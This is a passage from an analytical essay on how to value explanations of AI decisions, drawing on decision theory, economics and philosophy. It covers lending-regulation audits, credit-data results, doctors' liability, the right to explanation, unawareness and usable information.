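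The full 15 also depends on the law fixing the audit rate and the penalty. Without explanations, either auditing 42 percent of loans or a penalty of 84 would be enough to stop the misuse. With explanations, auditing 14 percent would be enough. A regulator free to set the audit rate should therefore value explanations by the audits they save, about 28 per 100 loans. At a cost of 10 per audit, that is 2.8 per loan.

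### Why the audit data show no benefit

After the requirement takes effect, auditors find no violations. An evaluator who fitted an information model to the auditors' data would put the chance of misuse at zero. The auditor's best choice would then be to penalize nobody, whatever the explanation showed, so the explanation's value on the benchmark would be zero. Its value would also be zero with data from before the requirement, because every loan then involved misuse and an ideal auditor who knew this would need no evidence.

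Both calculations hold the distribution of states fixed, but here it depends on whether the lender has to explain itself. Let $p_0(s)$ and $p_1(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ without and with the requirement, and let $w_0(s)$ and $w_1(s)$ be the average result for society in that state. The total effect of the requirement is

$$\sum_s p_0(s)\big[w_1(s)-w_0(s)\big]\;+\;\sum_s\big[p_1(s)-p_0(s)\big]\,w_1(s)$$

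The left sum is the benefit of a better-informed overseer if the lender's behavior stays the same. A fixed information model can count only this part, which is zero in the example because catching the lender only transfers money. The right sum is the benefit of the change in behavior. Misuse is worth −15 to society and its probability falls from 1 to 0, so this sum accounts for the entire benefit of 15.

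Real lenders would not all react alike. Suppose their gains from misuse are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Without explanations, everyone who gains more than 2.4 misuses the model, which is 76 percent of lenders. With explanations, the share falls to 28 percent, and society gains about 7.3 per loan. Yet auditors would find slightly more violations, 5.0 per 100 loans instead of 4.6, because they now detect most of the misuse they examine. A regulator who judged the policy by violations found could conclude that it had failed. A better test would be to require explanations from a random half of lenders and compare the harm to borrowers in the two halves.

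### Bad conduct or bad luck?

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) work through a similar case in *Regulating Algorithms*. A lender chooses between a risky rule that lends widely and a conservative one that lends only to safe borrowers. Its training data show either that the economy will certainly be weak or that it has a two-thirds chance of being strong. The lender always prefers the risky rule, but the regulator wants that rule only when the economy will probably be strong. Inspecting how the lender chose its rule costs the regulator $c$.

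| Policy | Lender's profit | Regulator's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 4 | 2 |
| Ban the risky rule | 2.5 | 2 |
| Severe penalty after any bad outcome | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inspect every model before use | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
| Inspect only after a bad outcome | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

The severe penalty fails because the economy may turn out weak even when the data looked good. The lender can't control that, so it cautiously turns down loans that the regulator would have wanted it to make. An inspection instead assesses whether the choice was reasonable given what the lender knew at the time.

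Under the last policy, the regulator inspects a quarter of the time and clears the lender at every inspection. The lender chooses the risky rule only when its data support it, because it would otherwise face a penalty. As in the audit example, inspections that never find a violation still produce the benefit.

A milder penalty, one that only wiped out the lender's profit, would have worked here without inspections. Gillis and colleagues point out that it could fail if the economy sometimes recovered after a bad signal. They also note that a regulator who could impose any penalty could align the lender's interests using outcomes alone. Explanations of conduct therefore matter most where the law caps fines or a firm could go bankrupt before paying them.

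The regulator may see only a summary of the model. The example includes a third, imprecise rule that neither side wants. If the risky and conservative rules treat most borrowers alike, a summary of overall behavior might distinguish the imprecise rule from the other two but not the risky rule from the conservative one. Such a summary would be useless to the regulator, who needs only to know whether the rule is the risky one.

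### Which summary should a regulator require?

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, turn this point into a general theory. The latest version of their paper, from May 2024, also contains the lending results described below. They assume that the lender's model is too complex for the regulator to take in whole. The regulator instead sees a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen variables, $x_S$, and can require its coefficients to take particular values, $\beta$. The lender then picks the most accurate model that meets the requirement:

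$$\hat f(x)=x_S^{\top}\beta+r(x)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the part of the lender's preferred model that the regression leaves out. The regulator controls how the prediction varies with the chosen variables, and the lender controls the rest.

In this model, the explanation always reports the coefficients that the regulator demanded, so it provides no information gain in the ordinary sense. However, the regulator could not enforce the rule without it.

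The alternative is to allow only simple models, such as a linear formula with five variables, which the regulator can read in full. This removes the conflict but also sacrifices accuracy. Let $f^L$ be the model the lender would like and $f^R$ the one the regulator would like. If both care about the same population of borrowers, the regulator does better by allowing complex models with an explanation whenever

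$$\min_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f^L-f^R-x_S^{\top}\beta)^2\big]\;<\;\min_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f^R-x_T^{\top}\beta)^2\big]$$

where $x_T$ are the variables that a simple model could use. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the explanation fails to capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's own ideal model that a simple formula can't express. Requiring simple models is therefore wasteful unless the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or a simple formula loses little.

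Sometimes the two sides agree about each person's risk and differ only in whom they care about. For example, a vendor might tune a diagnostic model to its own sample of patients, while a hospital cares about different ones. A sufficiently flexible model can be right about every type of patient in the vendor's sample, so the hospital has no need to restrict it. A simple model has to compromise between types of patient, which creates a conflict between the vendor and the hospital that the flexible model avoids.

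The inequality also shows which variables the explanation should cover. The best set is the one that most accurately predicts the disagreement, $f^L-f^R$. Blattner and colleagues call an explainer that covers this set a targeted explainer. An agnostic explainer instead covers the variables that best summarize the model's behavior on average, as many standard tools try to do.

One of their examples is a company whose hiring manager scores applicants on whether they have a college degree and whether they have gaps in their résumé. Suppose half of the applicants have a degree, 30 percent have gaps, and each fact moves the score by 0.2. The degree contributes 0.0100 to the variance in scores and the gaps contribute 0.0084, so an agnostic explainer limited to one variable would report on the degree. But if gaps are more common among women and the company is worried about discrimination, it needs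 to see the weight on gaps. More generally, an overseer who wants to narrow the difference between groups should ask about the variables that best predict group membership, even if they predict job performance or repayment poorly.

### The lending data

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models could use 518 variables, while the explanations and the simple models used five. One regulator wanted a smaller difference in average credit scores between minority applicants and others. The approval gap in the table is calculated as if the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85 percent.

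| Model | Approval gap (points) | Score gap (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic explainer | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted explainer, the approval gap almost disappears and the model's error rises by about 10 percent. The lender's simple model raises the error by 18 percent and leaves a larger gap, which is good evidence against insisting on simple models. The case for targeting is weaker, because the agnostic explainer already removes 3.7 of the 4.55 points. On the score gap, which is what this regulator cares about, the targeted explainer improves on the agnostic one by only 0.6 points. The near-zero approval gap may also be partly due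 to the 85 percent cutoff.

A second regulator cared about how well the model would predict defaults in a recession. The error in that scenario was 0.1778 without restrictions and 0.1513 with the regulator's ideal model. Targeting made little difference. The agnostic explainer lowered the error to 0.1564, which is 81 percent of the possible improvement, and the targeted one lowered it to 0.1555, which is 84 percent.

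The paper describes complex models with explanations as better for both sides, but in the recession case this depends on who picks the simple model. The lender gives the recession a weight of 20 percent, so its average error is 0.131 with the targeted explainer and 0.142 with the regulator's simple model. The lender would prefer a simple model of its own choosing, which would have an average error of 0.123.

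The recession is a stylized assumption in which 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down all default, while in good times they all repay. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data and exactly how the lender's aims differ from its own. A regulator that was wrong about the source of the conflict would target the wrong variables.

### What auditors need to see

A regulator can run such a regression without seeing inside the model, as long as it can get predictions for a suitable set of cases. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this black-box access and argue that auditors should have at least this much. Black-box access protects trade secrets, and it lets auditors use the same test on different kinds of model and attribute the results to the system itself. An explanation from the company offers less assurance because the company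 may choose what to include.

Black-box tests also can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, as Cen and Alur note. How much this matters depends on the question. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools for disparate impact, which means outcomes that differ between groups. An auditor can measure that from outcomes alone. In a discrimination case, however, finding a disparity is only the first step. As Gillis and colleagues describe US law, the main question is then whether the employer had a business justification for the policy, and answering it requires reasons.

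Companies often resist giving reasons by arguing that people would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that such claims can also hide self-serving behavior. They propose that strong disparities between groups, or errors that fall mostly on one side, should create a presumption in favor of further disclosure, which the company could try to rebut. This rule would work much like the policy of inspecting only after a bad outcome, because it would use easily gathered outcome data to determine who has to produce an explanation, which takes more work.

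Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the law's presumption, for example that the lender has complied, is the null hypothesis. Whoever wants to overturn that presumption carries the burden of proof. The auditor's threshold for rejecting it determines how often honest lenders fail the test. In the deterrence example, the 30 and 90 percent figures are the test's power, its chance of detecting real misuse. If the law presumed misuse instead, the lender would need the explanation to clear itself.

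### When transparency backfires

More information never hurts an ideal agent, but it can hurt an overseer, because the people under review may change their behavior when they know what the overseer will see. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows how this can happen when the person under review is an expert who cares only about appearing competent.

Suppose the expert is a fund manager who has to say whether a stock will rise or fall, and both are equally likely. Half of all managers are able, meaning that they always recognize a stock that will rise but can only guess about one that will fall. The other half guess every time. If investors see only whether the manager was right, managers do best by following their own judgment, and on average they are right 5/8 of the time. A success raises the investors' belief that the manager is able from 1/2 to 3/5.

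Now let the investors see the prediction too. If managers kept following their judgment, investors would form these beliefs:

| Prediction | Belief that the manager is able, if right | Belief that the manager is able, if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Fall | 1/2 | 0 |

Predicting a rise now makes a manager look at least as good whatever happens, so a manager who expects a fall has reason to hide it, and honest predictions can't last. Leaving aside mixed strategies, the only stable outcomes are those in which every manager makes the same prediction, whatever they privately think. Managers are then right half the time, and investors, who learn nothing about which managers are able, do worse than when they saw less.

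Prat concludes that information about the consequences of an expert's action helps the overseer, while information about the action can do harm. A later paper, *Costly transparency* (2012), finds that an overseer who already has a strong expectation about the state of the world should watch either the expert's action or its consequences, but not both.

An explanation of a decision is closer to information about the action than about its results. If a hospital reviewed a doctor's reasons every time the doctor overrode an AI, doctors might start to agree with the AI even when they had noticed something it missed, because the hospital expects competent doctors to agree. No experiment described here tests this, but the possibility is a reason to judge doctors partly by how their patients fare.

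The danger is smaller for the lender in the deterrence example. Prat contrasts his result with a 1979 theorem by the economist Bengt Holmström, which shows that more information about an agent never hurts a principal in a standard problem of hidden effort. The theorem assumes that the principal can tie rewards and penalties to everything it observes. Prat's expert is motivated by reputation, which nobody can fix in advance. Because the law can set fines in advance, the lender's situation is closer to Holmström's case, whereas a doctor building a career is closer to Prat's.

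### Justifying the use of an AI tool

Professionals may want explanations to protect themselves. In the comments on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, one reader argues that a radiologist who is liable for mistakes may rationally avoid a black box, even one that is more accurate than the average expert. If something goes wrong, the tool's high accuracy in testing may not excuse the radiologist. Explanations could then lead more doctors to use AI, even if the explained version performs somewhat worse.

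An invented example shows how this could happen. A doctor values a correct diagnosis at 1. The doctor loses 0.2 for a mistake if they can justify their reasoning, and 1.2 if they can only say that they followed the machine.

| Option | Accuracy | Doctor's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.760 |
| Unexplained AI | 88% | 0.88 − 0.12 × 1.2 = 0.736 |
| Explained AI | 85% | 0.85 − 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.820 |

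If the hospital offers only the unexplained AI, the doctor works without it and is right 80 percent of the time. If the hospital offers the explained AI, the doctor uses it and is right 85 percent of the time. An experiment that assigned doctors to use one tool or the other would show that the explained version was 3 points less accurate, but it would not measure the 5 points gained because doctors were willing to use it.

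Liability belongs in the doctor's utility function, since without it the evaluator can't predict which tool the doctor will use. But in a calculation for society, compensation paid to a patient is a transfer, like the lender's penalty, and counting it on top of the patient's injury would count the same harm twice. Legal fees and the time spent on a lawsuit still belong in that calculation because they use up resources.

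When a doctor's utility includes liability, an explanation can be valuable even if the doctor learns nothing from it. Proposition 1 does not allow for this, because the payoff then depends on whether the doctor can show reasons for the diagnosis, as well as on the diagnosis and the disease.

This value depends on the law. If courts accepted a tool's proven accuracy as a justification, a mistake with the unexplained AI would also carry a penalty of 0.2. The doctor's utility from using it would rise to 0.856, and patients would get its 88 percent accuracy. The doctor would also choose the unexplained AI under strict liability, where reasonable care is no defense. If every mistake carried a penalty of 1.2 regardless of the reasons, the doctor could reduce the total penalty only by making fewer mistakes.

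An explanation could also protect doctors from blame while leaving patients worse off. In the trial with deliberately biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps still lost 9.1 points of accuracy. If a court accepted a heat map as proof of careful review, the court would excuse those mistakes, and doctors would have less reason to question the AI. An explanation supports accountability only if it helps the court tell whether the doctor relied on the AI carefully.

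Decision-makers who refuse to look at an explanation may be penalized for it. *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of a lending experiment, reports that observers fined participants who accepted biased recommendations and whose interests matched the lender's. The fines were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender influenced the risk assessment. The observers were experiment participants, not judges, but their reaction suggests that making an explanation available can raise the standard to which others hold a decision-maker, even if the decision-maker never reads it.

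## What richer decision problems still leave out

An evaluator can enlarge a decision problem by adding the unknown model to the states, counting later patients, and including applicants, lenders and regulators as further agents. Even then, the problem seems to leave out four kinds of value. An institution may owe people reasons whether or not giving them improves the results. Someone's goals may change when they hear the reasons. An explanation may reveal a failure that nobody had thought of. It may also help people who can't work out everything their information implies.

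### Reasons owed to the people affected

Suppose two lenders use the same model, refuse the same applicants and correct the same mistakes. One gives every refused applicant a true reason, and the other gives none. By coincidence, both groups of applicants go on to do the same things with the same results. If the first lender still treats people better, explanations have a value that doesn't depend on their consequences. Many arguments for a right to explanation don't require this to be true.

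*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases that right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers the ability to influence the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The interest is strongest in hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid. For example, Washington, D.C., used a model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

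An enlarged decision problem can count much of this, as it did for the loan appeals. Vredenburgh discusses an Australian algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread people's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 2,000 a fortnight for six months and then nothing. The algorithm would average this to 1,000 a fortnight throughout, and the worker might be told to repay benefits they were entitled to while out of work. Stating the rule is enough to expose the mistake, and the benefit is that the false debt is cancelled.

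Vredenburgh's method of judging the costs of the right to explanation is harder to fit into a decision problem. It relies on contractualism, a moral theory on which a policy must be justifiable to each person. Suppose explanations would cost 10,000 borrowers $1 each and save one borrower from a mistaken loss of $5,000. In total, they would cost $5,000 more than they save. A contractualist would compare the one borrower's complaint about losing $5,000 with each other borrower's complaint about losing $1, and would probably favor the explanations. An evaluator could reach the same verdict by minimizing the largest individual loss instead of maximizing the total benefit. That calculation still counts only consequences, but the rule for combining them comes from moral argument.

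Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, makes the stronger claim that explanations are valuable in themselves, because unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. The paper offers three independent arguments for this, from participation, knowledge and actualization. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, collects similar views, including the view that a just trial must let defendants speak and present evidence even if the court would reach the right verdict anyway. Trials are probably the best case for the claim, because even guilty people would seem to have a complaint if an infallible machine convicted them without telling them the charge.

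In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply that such a right is usually unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare to support a right. This is a serious objection to arguments that defend the right by its consequences, since an audit might catch the same mistakes more cheaply. It is weaker against Colaner, because an audit can't replace giving reasons if giving reasons is part of treating someone as a person. But the impossibility objection still applies, because a lender can't owe applicants an explanation that nobody can give.

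Buijsman tries to avoid that problem by requiring an explanation of the decision rather than of the AI. A lender could use an opaque model as long as an employee could justify each refusal without referring to the model's output. Buijsman also disputes the view that accuracy is enough if only outcomes matter. In one study, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85 percent accurate than with one that was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. This argument rests on consequences, and Buijsman accepts that it would fail wherever an opaque system led to better results overall.

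A decision theorist could answer Colaner by adding respect to the utility. Let $e$ be 1 if the lender gives a true reason and 0 otherwise, and let $\lambda$ be the value of giving one:

$$u'(a,s,e)=u(a,s)+\lambda e$$

If giving a reason costs the lender 2 per applicant and has no other effect, the lender should give it when $\lambda$ is above 2. This makes the tradeoff explicit, but the evaluator has to choose $\lambda$, and no loan data could show that the choice was wrong.

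A commenter on Hullman's blog post suggested measuring whether decision-makers feel that an AI has respected their time and situation. Researchers could ask refused applicants a similar question. But applicants might rate a comforting false reason as highly as a true one, or higher. If people are owed the true reason, their satisfaction is easier to measure but doesn't show whether they received it.

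### Goals that change with the explanation

The same commenter imagined an AI counselor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would be more likely to regret it. When the counselor explains that the physics department mistreats women, the student is indignant and signs up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 50 percent chance of having no regrets if she studies physics and a 70 percent chance if she doesn't. The benchmark uses these chances as the utilities, 0.5 and 0.7. After hearing the explanation, she also cares about challenging the department, and would now rate physics at 0.8 and the alternative at 0.6.

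| Utility used to judge the choice | Without explanation (other major) | With explanation (physics) | Value of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original goals | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Her new goals | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The explanation does harm if judged by her original goals but helps if judged by her new ones, and the evaluator can't use the calculation to decide which goals to apply.

The best reply is that the student's goals never changed. She had always cared about how departments treat women, and the evaluator left this out. If the department's conduct is part of the state and her utility depends on it, the explanation is ordinary information. An evaluator could check this by asking students beforehand what they would do if they learned that a department mistreated women. The reply works for students who say they would sign up, but not for a student who would have said no and then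 changes her mind, or who had no view until she had to think about it.

An evaluator could also treat a student's future goals as an unknown state and give each possibility a probability. This would help if she already suspects that she might come to care about the department's conduct. But it leaves open whether her future goals should govern her present choice.

The worst-case method that Hullman and colleagues offer for uncertain payoffs does not solve this problem, because each of the many utility functions it considers stays the same with and without the information. For this student, the explanation itself changes the utility function.

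In the 2025 version of their paper, Hullman and colleagues conceded that decision theory may be poorly suited to some decisions, such as betting on a disruptive start-up. When the commenter raised the physics example, Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover explanations whose value appears when the decision problem is misspecified, and pointed to the paper's last paragraph. The 2026 version has no such paragraph. It says that any use case can become a decision task if someone can define the true state and the decision-maker is uncertain about it.

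The start-up may fail the first condition because the states would have to describe products and competitors that don't exist yet. There may also be too few similar bets to estimate the probabilities. Two investors with the same facts could reasonably choose differently, since the company's future depends partly on what each of them would do with it. The physics example meets both conditions, since whether the student will regret her major is a definite fact and she is uncertain about it. But the example lacks a settled utility, which neither condition covers.

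### Failures that nobody has listed

The benchmark's theory of choice goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who called the simplified situation in a decision problem a "small world". In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he observed that someone who took the proverb "look before you leap" to the extreme would have to plan for everything that could ever happen before doing anything. Savage thought this ridiculous and concluded that people have to apply the theory to small worlds that leave most possibilities out.

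An explanation can reveal a possibility that a small world leaves out. In the two-hospital example, the doctor considered only two versions of the model, one relying on the lungs (probability 0.7) and one on the scanner mark (0.3). Suppose the heat map highlights a drainage tube, which hospitals insert to treat the disease. The model may only be identifying patients who already have a diagnosis.

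An ideal agent whose list contains only the two original versions can't draw that conclusion. Suppose a map like this appears by chance 2 percent of the time if the model relies on the lungs, and 0.1 percent of the time if it relies on the mark. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{lungs}\mid\text{tube highlighted})=\frac{0.7\times0.02}{0.7\times0.02+0.3\times0.001}\approx0.98$$

The agent is now almost certain that the model is sound, so it follows the model and expects to be right 89 percent of the time. A real doctor might realize from the same map that the list was incomplete.

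A prior over known candidate models doesn't help here, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the possibilities the prior includes. Adding "something else" with a probability of 0.05 doesn't fix this unless the evaluator also specifies what that something is. Without that, the agent can't work out how often such a heat map would appear if "something else" were true, or how accurate the model would be. It needs the first to update on the map and the second to choose an action.

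The set of actions can be incomplete too. In the audit of a model's training data that Hullman and colleagues describe, the researcher can only choose from a given list of biases. A researcher who discovered a bias that wasn't on the list would have no action for reporting it.

Economists study this problem as unawareness. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they called reverse Bayesianism. When people discover a new possibility, they take probability from the old ones but keep the old ones in the same proportion to each other. Suppose the doctor gives the tube version a probability of one half. The lungs and the mark then share the other half and end up at about 0.49 and 0.01. If the tube version is right half the time on new patients, following the model gives an expected accuracy of

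$$0.49\times0.9+0.01\times0.5+0.5\times0.5\approx0.70$$

The doctor's own reading is right 75 percent of the time, so the doctor should now ignore the model. In hindsight, the discovery was worth about 0.05 per decision. Nobody could have calculated this beforehand, and nothing in the rule justifies giving the tube version one half rather than one tenth.

A defender of the benchmark can reply that people often know they are missing something. In later work, Karni and Vierø let a decision-maker assign a probability to discovering a consequence they can't yet describe. An evaluator could similarly use past audits to estimate the value of looking for unlisted flaws, without having to name the next one. If an explanation method had exposed an unlisted flaw in 12 of 100 audits, and the discoveries had prevented an average loss of 50 each, the method would be worth about 6 per audit, before costs.

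This is a good partial answer, but it requires past audits that resemble the next one and a record of what auditors would have found without explanations. Researchers can also plant a flaw that participants don't know about, as in the experiments with hospital tags. Finding it counts as behavioral value because the flaw is on the evaluator's list but not on the participants', though researchers can only plant flaws they can imagine.

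### Information that takes work to use

A heat map that adds no information by Claude Shannon's usual measure could still help a doctor with little time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) makes this idea precise by restricting how an agent can turn signals into predictions.

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of prediction rules that the agent is able to use. Each rule $g$ takes a signal $V$ and gives a probability for each state $S$. The agent's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average error that any available rule can achieve, and usable information is the reduction in that error:

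$$H_{\mathcal{G}}(S\mid V)=\inf_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 g[V](S)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{G}}(V\to S)=H_{\mathcal{G}}(S\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{G}}(S\mid V)$$

If $\mathcal{G}$ contains every possible rule, this is the same as Shannon's measure. With fewer rules, processing a signal can increase its usable information, which is impossible under Shannon's measure.

Suppose a scan can show two signs, each present half the time and independent of the other. The patient has the disease exactly when one sign is present without the other. Knowing whether each sign is present settles the diagnosis, so the scan contains one bit of information about the disease. But a doctor with time to check only one sign learns nothing about the disease, because its chance is one half either way. If an explanation states that exactly one sign is present, the doctor can check this statement instead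 of a sign and learn whether the patient has the disease.

The same restriction fits the decision benchmark. Instead of the best action for every signal, the evaluator looks for the best decision rule within the agent's abilities:

$$R_V^{\mathcal{G}}=\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathbb{E}\big[u(g(V),s)\big]$$

Here the rules output actions instead of probabilities. In the example, a correct diagnosis has utility 1 and a wrong one has utility 0, so the explanation raises the benchmark from 0.5 to 1. An explanation that only reported whether the left-hand sign was present would leave it at 0.5. The calculation can therefore distinguish a useful explanation from a useless one, even though both are functions of the same scan.

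Hullman and colleagues present this idea informally in the appendix to the 2026 version of their paper. They suggest that LIME and SHAP could make it easier to work out the probability of disease from the prediction and explanation than from the image. An evaluator could use the theory of usable information to test this, once somebody has specified what doctors can do.

Specifying $\mathcal{G}$ is the main difficulty, because evaluators who choose it after seeing how doctors performed can make almost any explanation look useful. The theory also assumes that the agent can always ignore a signal, so usable information is never negative. Real people may be unable to ignore a colorful heat map, which is one way the behavioral value can fall below zero. Even so, accounting for limited computation requires the least change of the four, since it keeps the states and the utility and changes only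 the assumption about what the agent can work out.

### A listener who may face many decisions

People often ask for an explanation before they know what they will use it for. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) offers perhaps the most general way to model this. In this account, a speaker answers "why did this happen?" for a listener who is uncertain about the facts or about what causes what. Any true answer has to name a cause, and the best answer is the one that most helps the listener with whatever they have to do next.

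Let $w$ be the true situation and $R(a,w)$ the listener's reward for action $a$. The goodness of an answer $m$ is the improvement in expected reward:

$$\text{Goodness}(m,w)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid m)\,R(a,w)-\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,R(a,w)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability of each action before the listener hears the answer, and $\pi$ is the probability afterward. In the full model, the listener also considers why the speaker chose this answer over others. If the speaker doesn't know which decision the listener faces, the reward becomes a weighted sum over several decisions, $\sum_i w_i R_i(a_i,w)$, where $w_i$ is the chance of facing decision $i$.

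In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He thinks it equally likely that thatch alone causes such fires, that drought alone does, that it takes both, or that either is enough. In fact it takes both. The answers "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But only the first bears directly on whether Bob should replace his roof.

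The paper's payoffs make the difference between the two answers smaller than it sounds. Replacing the roof has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of 1 if drought alone is to blame and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.5. A perfectly rational Bob would choose to replace the roof without hearing either answer, and neither would change his choice. The thatch answer is better in the paper's calculation because Bob sometimes chooses wrongly, and does so less often when the difference between his options is larger.

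Raising the cost of a needless new roof turns this into information gain. If the payoff from keeping the roof were 4 when drought alone was to blame, the average payoff from keeping it would be 0.25, so Bob would keep it. Hearing about the thatch would rule out the only case in which keeping it is better, so he would replace it and avoid a loss of 1. He would gain nothing from hearing about the drought, because he would still keep the roof.

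Harding and colleagues propose a stand-in, called the manipulation game, for cases where nobody can list the listener's decisions. The listener picks one factor to change and is scored on how likely that change is to alter the outcome. The game rewards a general understanding of causes, which is useful for many decisions.

But the manipulation game doesn't reward everything that people ask about. In another of the paper's examples, Bob asks why Alice is tanned and learns that she has been to Rome. He already knows how sun and tanning salons cause tans, but not which of them was responsible this time. The score in the manipulation game depends on how the causes work in general, not on what happened to Alice, so her answer would be worth zero, although Bob might be satisfied with it. To give her answer a value, we would need a different decision problem or a reward for satisfying Bob's curiosity.

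The account also doesn't resolve some of the earlier difficulties. Each possible decision has a fixed reward, so an explanation can't change what the listener wants. For simplicity, the listener's possible situations all contain the same variables, so the listener can't discover a new one. The account does subtract the effort of producing and understanding an answer from the answer's usefulness. According to a footnote, the amount subtracted could also reflect politeness. That would capture a little of what people mean by respect, but it also shows how easily another benefit can be added to the formula.

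### When adding a term explains nothing

For any benefit $b$ attributed to explanations, an evaluator can define a new utility function that adds $b$ whenever an explanation is present. The calculated value of the explanation then rises by exactly $b$. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares signals under utilities that depend only on the action and the state. If adding $b$ in this way counts as including the benefit, the claim that decision theory covers every benefit is trivial.

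Philosophers have raised a similar objection to Bas van Fraassen's view that context determines which facts are relevant to an explanation. Harding and colleagues summarize the objection as the claim that, without limits on relevance, anything could explain anything else. They respond by requiring explanations to cite causes and scoring them on how much they help the listener. But a critic could make the same objection to the listener's reward if the evaluator is free to choose it afterward.

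Three tests would separate a formalization that does real work from one that only relabels a benefit:

1. The evaluator fixes the actions, states, utilities and any limits on the agent before seeing the data.
2. The benefit appears in an outcome that someone can measure separately from whether people received an explanation.
3. The calculation could show that the explanation has no value.

The loan appeal can pass all three tests. The lender can decide in advance what a corrected refusal is worth and count the corrections. A stated reason would have no value if reviewers ignored appeals, or if a copy of the record led to the same corrections at the same cost. The respect term $\lambda e$ fails the second and third tests because the only outcome it counts is that the lender gave a reason, and it adds $\lambda$ whenever that happens. Colaner could still be right that reasons have this value,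 but the calculation provides no evidence for it.

To handle changing goals, an evaluator could record what students want before they hear any reasons. The evaluator could then count how many students the explanation helped by their original goals, but couldn't tell from this whether their new goals were better. To handle unlisted failures, the evaluator could commit to counting every confirmed flaw that an explanation led someone to find, using a harm scale fixed in advance. A comparison group without explanations would show how many of those flaws auditors would have found anyway. To handle limited computation, researchers could measure what doctors can do on one set of scans and use those limits to predict which explanations will help them on another.

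Hullman and colleagues give an example of a calculation that can show when explanations have little value. They reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, with four kinds of AI explanation. Except for one kind used with the book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Hullman and colleagues say their framework would have predicted this if someone had applied it before the study. They already had the results when they did the calculation, so it doesn't pass the first test. But a research team could run the same calculation on a pilot group before recruiting anyone else.
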